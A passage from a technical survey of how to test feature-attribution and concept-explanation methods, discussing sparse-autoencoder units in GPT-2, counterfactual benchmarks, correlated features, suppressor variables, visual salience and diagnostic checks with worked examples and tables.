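Autoencoder units can also serve as the features for an ordinary attribution method. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tried this on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using an autoencoder that rewrites one layer's activations in terms of 32,768 units. They trained two classifiers to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews, based on the units' activity at the end of the sentence. A logistic regression reached 76.1% accuracy. A small neural network,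 restricted to 116 frequently active units that the regression also used, reached 73.5%. The researchers then applied SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input (measured from the average input) to both classifiers.

The oracle is the shift in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word when one unit inside the network is changed. The change is either deletion, which sets the unit to zero, or steering, which adds to its activity. The table gives Spearman's rho between the attributions and these shifts. "Importance" compares absolute values, and "direction" keeps the signs. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

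| Classifier and attribution | Deletion, 20 random units: importance, direction | Steering, all 116 units: importance, direction |
|---|---|---|
| Regression: SHAP and both gradient methods | −0.05, −0.16 | 0.26*, −0.05 |
| Regression: its weights | −0.18, 0.45 | 0.10, 0.41* |
| Small network: SHAP | 0.19, −0.14 | 0.28*, −0.16 |
| Small network: integrated gradients | 0.11, −0.29 | 0.28*, −0.05 |
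| Small network: gradient times input | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.20, −0.03 |
| Small network: size of its weights | −0.40, – | −0.01, – |

We can conclude little from the deletion column, since with 20 units chance alone gives rho a standard deviation of 0.23. The steering results are firmer, but most were not significant after the correction. Xie and Al-Moubayed found that 4 of 8 tests remained significant for the regression and 2 of 7 for the small network. SHAP and the two gradient methods are identical on a linear model, so the regression's 4 significant results amount to two separate findings. When the researchers repeated the steering test on ten random draws of 20 units, none of the 150 tests was significant after the correction.

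On the small network, the three attribution methods agreed with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) much better than they agreed with the oracle. This is direct evidence that agreement between methods is a poor substitute for agreement with an oracle.

It's less clear that SHAP failed. SHAP is exact for a linear model, so its low scores on the regression can't come from errors in explaining the regression. The attributions explain a classifier that takes GPT-2's units as input, whereas the oracle measures the words GPT-2 outputs, and GPT-2 may use different units to produce them.

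The correlations for direction have another problem. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged signed SHAP values over 2,000 sentences. For the regression, the average for unit $j$ is

$$w_j(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the unit's weight, $\bar{x}_j$ its mean activity in those sentences, and $\mu_j$ its mean activity in 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference between the means is mostly sampling noise, and its sign is close to a coin flip. The weights keep their signs, which would explain why they alone predicted direction.

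Attributions for single sentences avoid this averaging. In a deletion test on 100 sentences, SHAP's average correlation on the regression was 0.41 for importance. Much of that came from units that were inactive in the sentence, since deleting them can't change anything. Among active units, the correlation was 0.20 for importance and 0.14 for direction on the regression, and 0.08 and 0.09 on the small network.

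In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) explained the language model's own output instead. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, they used the gradient to predict whether deleting a unit would raise or lower the output. Among deletions that had any effect, the prediction was right in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions from a linear classifier trained on the units were right in only 17% to 35%, worse than guessing. Predicting the direction of a change is easier than ranking units by importance, but the contrast suggests that much of the weakness in Xie and Al-Moubayed's results came from explaining one model and testing another.

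### How deletion disturbs other units

Deleting a unit can also change units in later layers, whose activity depends on the output of earlier layers, so deletion does not provide a clean ground truth for evaluating attributions.

The effect is abrupt in a common type of autoencoder, TopK, which keeps only the $k$ strongest units and sets the others to zero. Suppose $k$ is 2 and three units in a later layer have strengths of 5, 4 and 3.9, so only the first two are active. If deleting a unit in an earlier layer lowers the second unit's strength from 4 to 3.8, the second unit switches off and the third switches on. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found that recomputing which units are the $k$ strongest makes predictions of activity after a deletion far more accurate.

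The measured effect of deleting a unit includes the effects of every other unit that switches on or off afterwards. If a newly active unit carries similar information, the output hardly changes and the deleted unit looks unimportant. The measurement is still correct as the effect of removing the unit, but a reader could wrongly conclude from it that the model didn't use the unit for this input.

Xie and Al-Moubayed suspect a related effect when words are removed. They made 100 pairs of sentences that differed in one sentiment word or short phrase, and tested whether attributions could pick out the units whose activity had changed. When the edit added sentiment, SHAP reached an AUROC of 0.79. When it removed a sentiment word, SHAP scored 0.52, about chance, although GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of these pairs. The researchers suggest that removing a word spreads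 small changes over many units. Another possible reason is that the attributions describe the edited sentence, where the units for the missing word are already inactive.

One safeguard is to measure the side effects of deleting a unit. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* does this in its toy model by comparing the fall in the matching feature with the average change in all the other features. This is possible because the toy model's features are known, unlike GPT-2's.

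### Counterfactual texts from a causal model

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) avoids deletion by generating the text again with one concept changed. A set of equations determines how concepts influence one another, and the large language model GPT-4o turns the resulting concept values into a text, guided by a fixed template and a fictional author. To make the counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, let the equations update whatever depends on it, and have GPT-4o write a new text with the same template, author and random noise. The oracle is the difference between the tested model's predictions for the two texts.

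The three datasets contain interviews with nurses, for predicting workplace violence, forum posts about symptoms, for predicting a disease, and personal statements, for rating job applicants. They have between 932 and 1,317 pairs of texts each. In the first, the level of violence is

$$Y = 0.5(G + D) - 0.2(A + R + L + T + S) + 0.8 + \text{noise},$$

rounded to 0, 1 or 2. $G$ is gender (1 for male), $D$ is the department, and the other letters stand for age, race, licence, tenure and seniority, all coded as numbers. Apart from the rounding, this is a weighted sum, so the dataset is no test of AND or OR.

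In the equations, gender also influences the department. Before rounding, changing a nurse from female to male adds 0.5 to $Y$ directly and about 0.25 more through the department. The oracle counts both as the effect of gender, so a model that used only the department would still appear sensitive to gender. That result is correct for someone who wants to know how predictions differ between men and women, but it would mislead an auditor who asks whether the model uses gender itself.

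Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five language models with two measures. Error distance measures how far the predicted change in output is from the actual change, so 0 is perfect. Order-faithfulness is the share of pairs of concept changes that the explanation ranks correctly by how much each raises a class's probability. Random ordering would score about 0.5.

Several of the methods use matching. This simple approach finds real texts that are similar to the original but have the desired value of the concept, then takes the difference between the model's predictions for those texts and for the original.

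| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by an encoder trained on the same labels | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by exact predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching by an encoder without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
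| LEACE (erases a concept from the activations; disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The winning encoder is a version of DeBERTa, which is also one of the five models being explained. When explaining DeBERTa, it scored 0.88 for order-faithfulness, compared with 0.78 for the next method. On GPT-4o, its lead was only 0.70 to 0.68. Part of its success probably comes from resembling the model it explains.

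Counterfactuals written by a language model had outperformed matching on CEBaB, an older benchmark for which people wrote the counterfactuals. Toker and colleagues argue that CEBaB favoured methods that edit text as a person would. Their own benchmark may favour matching, because the matched texts come from the same equations and the same writer as the oracle.

The team also tested ConceptSHAP, which combines TCAV directions with Shapley values, by having it rank concepts by overall effect in the three models they had trained themselves. Its order-faithfulness was 0.44 for violence, 0.33 for disease and 0.45 for job applicants, all below chance. The best matching method averaged 0.92, 0.86 and 0.85 on the same models. However, ConceptSHAP divides credit for predictive performance, while the oracle measures how far predictions move, so their rankings don't have to agree.

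The oracle depends on GPT-4o expressing each concept in the text. Human readers found all the intended values in the forum posts and 97.9% in the interviews, but only 84.7% in the job applicants' statements. A concept missing from the text can't affect the tested model directly.

### Explanations made of random concepts

Some methods find concept directions without labelled examples and give each one an importance score. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that earlier tests made such explanations look better than they are. They reject deletion as a test because nobody knows how to remove one concept completely without affecting others, and because the altered activations may be unlike any the network normally produces.

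Their alternative, SURF, checks whether the explanation is enough to reconstruct the output. It multiplies each concept's activity by its importance, adds up the products for each class, and compares the results with the network's scores for all classes. In terms of probabilities, the error is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat{p}_i|,$$

averaged over the test images, where $p_i$ is the network's probability for class $i$ and $\hat{p}_i$ is the reconstructed one. It runs from 0 to 1.

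Kumar and Ahuja then tested the measures on an image network trained to recognise about 100 kinds of object. For the "perfect" explanation, they took the directions and importances from the weights of the network's last layer. They made it worse by replacing the importances with random numbers, then worse again by replacing the directions too. A sound measure should give a lower score each time. The table shows how often the reconstruction picked the same class as the network.

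| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-SHAP-Eval | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE-Eval | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

C-SHAP-Eval, the measure published with ConceptSHAP, scored random concepts far above the perfect explanation. It trains an extra network with a million parameters to recover the output from the concepts, and random directions evidently kept enough information for this to work. ICE-Eval detected the random concepts but not the random importances, because it doesn't use importances.

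Even under SURF, random importances barely worsened the choice of class, but they raised SURF's probability error from 0 to 0.862. A test that checks only the winning class can therefore fail to detect that importance scores are random.

Kumar and Ahuja next used SURF to compare seven methods, with five concepts per class. On the object images, the sparse autoencoder had the lowest probability error, 0.195. ConceptSHAP's error was 0.882, almost the same as the 0.883 for a completely random explanation. On facial attributes, the autoencoder matched the network's predictions 81.9% of the time, while a method that represents each concept by several directions instead of one matched them 96.6% of the time.

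SURF applies only to a network's last layer, where the class scores are weighted sums. If a prediction depends on two concepts together (AND) or on either of them (OR), the network has to compute that combination in an earlier layer. A good SURF score therefore can't show that an explanation captures an AND or an OR. Kumar and Ahuja leave the extension to earlier layers for future work.

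## Why is attribution accurate for some features and not for others in the same model?

On the six-concept example, occlusion had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with the oracle, yet it gave D and E no credit whenever both were present. A good average can hide a badly explained feature. An evaluator can find such features by measuring per-feature agreement, which compares attributions with oracle scores for one feature at a time across many inputs.

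### Agreement one feature at a time

Suppose the six concepts are independent, each is present in half of the inputs, and Shapley values with a zero baseline are the oracle. For D, four cases are equally common:

| D | E | Occlusion's score for D | Shapley value of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The Pearson correlation between the last two columns is 0.87. The same calculation for every feature gives:

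| | A | B and C | D and E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the oracle | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | undefined |
| Mean squared error | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 |

Occlusion doubles B's score on every input that contains both B and C. B's correlation is still 1 because correlation ignores scale, but its mean squared error is the largest in the table. F's correlation is undefined because its scores never vary, although occlusion's scores for F are always correct. A report by feature therefore needs a measure of error as well as a correlation.

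Per-feature agreement can be perfect while agreement within each input is poor. If a method multiplied D's Shapley value by ten and left the others alone, D's correlation would stay at 1, but on the full input D would score 5 and outrank A. The opposite can also happen. Suppose a model adds three measurements, all between 0.9 and 1.1, with weights of 10, 5 and 1. A method that returned the weights plus a little random noise would rank the features correctly on every input, but its scores for any one feature would vary only with the noise and so would be unrelated to the oracle's.

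### How the concepts combine

Occlusion is exact for A, misses redundant concepts and counts jointly needed ones twice, so the combination rule alone can make a method accurate for some features and inaccurate for others in the same model. How often occlusion is wrong depends on the data. Suppose D and E are each still present in half of the inputs, but their presence has a correlation of 0.8. Then only one in ten inputs that contain D lacks E, and occlusion's per-feature correlation for D falls from 0.87 to 0.56. If D and E always occur together, occlusion gives both of them zero on every input. Its scores for A stay exact in both cases. The crop-mapping network was a practical example, since its two satellite pictures were redundant for "complex cultivation" but not for inland water.

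### Correlated features

Correlation causes trouble even when a model only adds up its features. Chen and colleagues studied the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the input $(1, 1, 1)$, with features that average zero. If the features are independent, their Shapley values are 1, 2 and 3. Now let $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of $\rho$, and fill in unknown features from matching cases. The Shapley values become

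$$1, \qquad 2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}, \qquad 3 - \tfrac{\rho}{2}.$$

As $\rho$ approaches 1, the scores of the second and third features both approach 2.5, although one has a larger weight. The first feature keeps its exact score. Chen and colleagues also found that estimates of these scores converge more slowly as correlation increases.

The other way to fill in unknown features ignores the correlation and returns 1, 2 and 3 whatever $\rho$ is. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that it can therefore show whether a model depends on body mass index or on weight. But it also runs the model on unrealistic combinations, such as a two-metre adult who weighs 40 kilograms. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots these artificial inputs for two correlated features, and many lie well outside the training data. Unlike a linear model, a neural network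 may behave unpredictably there, and any resulting error falls mainly on the correlated features.

Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five explanation methods on artificial data with a known oracle and found that correlation between features affected explanation quality more than the choice of method did.

### Credit for concepts that the network ignores

Correlation can also make a concept seem important when it has no influence on the network. Analysts commonly test for concepts inside a network with a linear probe, a simple regression that predicts a concept from one layer's activations. They treat the concept as important if the probe predicts it well. If a layer encodes patients' sex, and income has a correlation of $r$ with sex, a probe for income can explain about $r^2$ of the variation in income (36% for $r = 0.6$), even if the network does not encode income.

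Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *ICON decomposition*. They generated small images of coloured shapes together with 100 concepts, of which only 15 influenced the images. The other 85 therefore had a true importance of zero, but 60 of them had a correlation of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 with one of the 15. The team trained 90 networks to predict a yes-or-no outcome from the images, then gave each method 500 test images and 30 of the concepts. For the oracle, they set a concept to each of its possible values and calculated how much of a layer's variance this accounted for.

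As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance scores from linear probes for irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12. The scores from ICON, the team's own method, grew by a factor of at most 1.2.

ICON measures how much of a layer's variance each concept explains after accounting for the others. It first finds weighted combinations of the concepts and the outcome that vary closely with the layer's activations. Within each combination, it adds the concepts to a regression one by one, starting with the largest weight. ICON credits each concept only with variance that the earlier ones left unexplained, so a concept that merely accompanies a stronger one gets almost no credit.

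This rule can give too little credit to a concept that the network uses. Suppose an activation equals $c_1 + 0.9c_2$, and the two concepts have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6. ICON processes $c_1$ first and gives it 82% of the credit, which leaves 18% for $c_2$, although their weights are almost equal. The simulation could not reveal this problem because the 15 influential concepts were independent of one another.

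Rane and colleagues also tested a skin-cancer network whose training images didn't contain one artefact, the outline of a microscope lens. They added the artefact to the test images and varied its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The linear probe's score for the artefact rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total, while ICON's stayed below 1% in the last two layers. Since only the test data changed, the rise in the probe's score can't reflect anything the network had learned.

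### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Another effect of correlation appears only when developers train a model more than once. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of correlated features can have all of these properties:

- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model in question relies on it more.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
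- It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties.

The only assumption, called the Rashomon property, is that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. "Relies on" here refers to a feature's overall importance, such as its average absolute SHAP value.

The proof takes a few lines, and the team checked it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. In a credit model, for example, a complete ranking must put either income or debt ratio above the other, say income. If the ranking is stable, income ranks above debt ratio for every model. But by assumption some model relies more on debt ratio, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

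Correlation between features makes the theorem's assumption plausible, although the proof does not use correlation. If two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each should rank higher about half the time. In a breast cancer dataset, the order of such features differed between retrained models about 48% of the time. But if one of two correlated features is clearly more useful, it may rank higher in every model, and then the theorem does not apply to that pair.

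The size of the effect is less certain. For boosted trees, which add many small decision trees in sequence, the theory predicts that if two features are correlated at 0.9, the model will split on one of them 5.3 times as often as on the other. But the measured ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees.

The theorem helps explain uneven benchmark scores. If the oracle comes from the data and gives two interchangeable features equal importance, a method that correctly reports that the model relies more on one of them loses points only on that pair. The theorem doesn't mean that SHAP is wrong about any particular model. An auditor who explains only the model in use can give up stability and keep the other two properties.

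Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over 25 or more retrained models, which makes interchangeable features tie. This gives up completeness, and the averages describe the training procedure rather than the model that makes the decisions.

### Suppressors

Gjølbye and colleagues give the shortest example of a suppressor, a feature that helps a model only by cancelling noise in another. Let $s$ be the label, $d$ independent noise, and

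$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

A linear score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ equals $w_1s + (w_1 + w_2)d$. The noise $d$ cancels only if $w_2 = -w_1$, so the best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $s$.

Suppose $s$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d$ has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. A model that sees only $x_1$ is right 69% of the time. One that sees only $x_2$ is right 50% of the time, which is chance. With both features, the model is always right. For $s = 1$ and $d = 2$, the input is $(3, 2)$ and the scores are:

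| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Occlusion, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values (zero baseline) | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley values (unknown features filled in from matching cases) | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Covariance of each feature with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

Only the covariance gives the suppressor zero. Filling in unknown features from matching cases doesn't help, because $x_2$ becomes informative once $x_1$ is known.

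Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the more general case in which the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. If that correlation is $c$ and the noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the best weight for the suppressor is $-cs_1/s_2$ times the weight of the informative feature. With $c = 0.9$ and $s_1$ three times $s_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.7 times as large. Showing only the top-ranked features therefore won't reliably remove suppressors. Deletion tests won't expose them either, because deleting a suppressor makes the model less accurate.

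### Is it an error to credit a suppressor?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, at least for the purposes people usually have in mind. Otherwise a scientist may look for a cause that doesn't exist, or a doctor may reject a sound model because the explanation highlights something irrelevant to the disease.

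*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example of how a high attribution could mislead. A blood marker indicates a disease that men and women get equally often, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A good model therefore uses sex to correct the marker. A clinician who sees a high attribution for sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

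Chen and colleagues' distinction between being true to the model and true to the data supports the opposite answer, because a model that computes $x_1 - x_2$ depends on $x_2$.

Haufe and colleagues reply that such examples cast doubt on the idea of a model "using a feature". They say that in their version, changing the suppressor wouldn't even change the model's output. That is true if the change happens in the world, because more noise in $x_2$ also means more noise in $x_1$, and the two cancel. But if a clerk mistypes $x_2$ and leaves $x_1$ alone, the output changes by the full amount of the mistake. Much of the dispute is about which of these changes matters to the user. Someone checking a model's sensitivity to faulty data needs to see the suppressor, whereas someone looking for causes of a disease does not. Crediting a suppressor is correct for an oracle that describes the model.

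A stricter rule that credits only features that predict the label on their own would remove suppressors but also discard real interactions. Martin and Haufe (2026) illustrate this in *cc-Shapley* with the product of two coin flips. Their example works only if the flips are coded as $1$ and $-1$, which makes the product an XOR. If they are coded as $0$ and $1$, the product is an AND, and each flip partly predicts it on its own.

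They propose a correction that uses causal knowledge. In their example, a doctor measures blood sugar to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast:

$$\text{blood sugar} = 85 + 0.4 \times \text{carbohydrates} + 40 \times \text{diabetes} + \text{noise}$$

A healthy patient's blood glucose would be near 93 after a breakfast with 20 grams of carbohydrate and near 125 after one with 100 grams. A reading of 135 therefore suggests diabetes after the smaller breakfast but is not a concern after the larger one. As a result, ordinary Shapley values show carbohydrates as lowering the risk of diabetes, even though eating more of them does not protect against it.

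Martin and Haufe's version calculates what would happen if someone set the blood sugar to a given value instead of observing it. Breakfast would then provide no information about diabetes, so its score falls to zero. The method requires a correct diagram of what causes what. Because the score describes the relation between breakfast and diabetes, a zero doesn't mean that a trained model ignores breakfast.

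### Visually striking features

In images, a feature may get a high attribution score because it stands out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. They trained networks on three versions of the data. In the confounded version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark, so the watermark helped to predict the label. In the balanced version, half of each class had it, and in the third, no image did. They then explained each network's predictions on the same test photographs, with and without the watermark.

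When the watermark was present, the average attribution inside its area, ignoring signs, was about twice the average over the whole image. When it was absent, the two averages were about equal. This held however the network had been trained. Across the five attribution methods, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio between these averages, while whether the network had trained on confounded or balanced data explained only 2% to 3%.

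The two networks differed much more in how they used the watermark than in the size of their attributions. The confounded network's AUROC for telling cats from dogs fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer matched the label. The balanced network scored 0.89 with or without watermarks in the test data. An auditor could hardly have told from the attribution sizes which network had the problem.

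The watermark's ratio was highest in the networks trained without watermarks. This may not be an error, since adding watermarks to half of the test images lowered these networks' AUROC from 0.90 to 0.87. The researchers did not measure how much the watermark changed each network's score on each image, so the experiment has no ground truth for the size of the attributions. They also ignored the signs of the attributions, which may have hidden a real difference, because only the confounded network would be expected to use the watermark consistently as evidence for "dog".

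The researchers repeated the experiment with the colours encoded in reverse, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values. The pictures were the same, but the watermark's ratio for integrated gradients now fell in the confounded and balanced networks instead of rising. It also fell for a version of SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network layer by layer. This is probably because these methods multiply by the pixel's value or by its distance from a baseline, usually zero. A bright watermark is far from zero in the usual encoding and close to it in the reversed one. Two other methods still highlighted the watermark, probably because they respond to its sharp edges.

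A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and separated brightness from colour. Four of the five methods attributed more to brightness in brightened photographs and less in darkened ones, whether or not brightness had helped to predict the label during training.

Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions depend more on how the test image looks than on what the network has learned. Their evidence supports this for one type of network, with methods at their default settings. They did not compare the attribution the watermark received with the attribution the cats and dogs received, which may have been just as high.

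### Small weights

Methods that estimate attributions from random samples have a similar absolute error for every feature, so the relative error is largest for the weakest ones. Suppose LIME fits an unweighted linear model to 50 random on-off versions of the six-concept input. Scatter from the interactions gives every slope a standard error of about 0.17:

| Concept | True slope | Typical error as a share of the slope |
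|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6% |
| B, C | 1 | 17% |
| D, E | 0.5 | 35% |
| F | 0 | – |

F will typically get a score of about 0.17, either positive or negative. If the model also added a seventh concept with a weight of 0.1, the fit would give that concept the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. Reducing the error to a tenth of its size takes about a hundred times as many samples. Shapley sampling doesn't have this problem with a concept that the model simply adds, because the concept's gain is the same in every order.

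Retraining adds another source of noise. Caraker and colleagues compare the gap between two features' average importance, $\Delta$, with the standard deviation $\sigma$ of that gap across retrained models. To rank the pair reliably, they recommend averaging over about

$$\frac{2.71\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. If the gap is half as large as the noise, 11 models are enough. If it is a tenth as large, the number is 271.

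The evidence from trained networks is less direct. In the study that reassigned the labels of bird photographs, SHAP was less accurate for fainter watermarks, but these may also be harder for the network to detect.

### Rare concepts and values near the baseline

Evidence on rare concepts is lacking because none of the benchmarks discussed so far varies how often a concept occurs while keeping its effect on the model fixed.

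A concept that occurs in 1% of inputs will appear about five times in a test set of 500, so its per-feature correlation depends on a handful of cases. Averaging over all inputs also understates a rare concept's effect. If the concept adds 3 points to the score whenever it occurs, its average attribution is 0.03, less than the 0.05 for a concept that adds 0.1 points on half of the inputs. A network may also fail to learn a rare concept, in which case a low attribution would be correct.

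Baseline values certainly affect accuracy, because the formulas for integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give zero to a feature that equals its fixed baseline. If the baseline is the average applicant, income gets almost no attribution for anyone with a near-average income, and estimation noise can easily exceed that small amount. The way designers encode a feature can cause the same problem, as it did in the hand-built chemistry network that represented oxygen by zeros and in the watermark experiment with reversed colours.

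### How to find the cause

A low score for one feature is compatible with most of these causes. To separate them, an evaluator can change one thing at a time and watch that feature:

| Possible cause | What to change | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation noise | Repeat with new random samples, then with more of them | The score moves, then settles |
| Baseline | Use a second baseline | The score changes sharply |
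| Redundancy | Remove two features together | The score falls by more than the two single losses combined |
| Joint need | Remove two features together | The score falls by less than the two single losses combined |
| Correlation | Test the same model on data where the features are unrelated | The attribution changes although the model hasn't |
| Visual salience | Compare networks that do and don't rely on the feature | The attribution is about the same for both |

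In the six-concept example, D and E would show the sign of redundancy, and B and C that of joint need.

Suppressors need a different check, because neither a suppressor nor a member of an XOR pair predicts the label on its own. The method in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) can help by splitting a feature's overall importance into what the feature contributes alone, what comes from interactions, and what comes from statistical dependence on other features. In an XOR of two independent coin flips, all the importance comes from the interaction. In the linear suppressor example there is no interaction, and $x_2$ is useful only because it shares noise with $x_1$.

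An experiment that tests an attribution can accidentally change two things at once. Rane and colleagues studied a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where chance is 50%. According to ICON, the network relied mainly on sex. The team retrained it on a subset of the data in which sex no longer correlated with drinking, and accuracy fell to 53.3%. This supports ICON's result, but the subset was also smaller, which can lower accuracy by itself. Retraining on an equally small subset that kept the correlation would separate the two effects.

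The results should then list, for each feature, the correlation, the average error, and the number of inputs that contained it.
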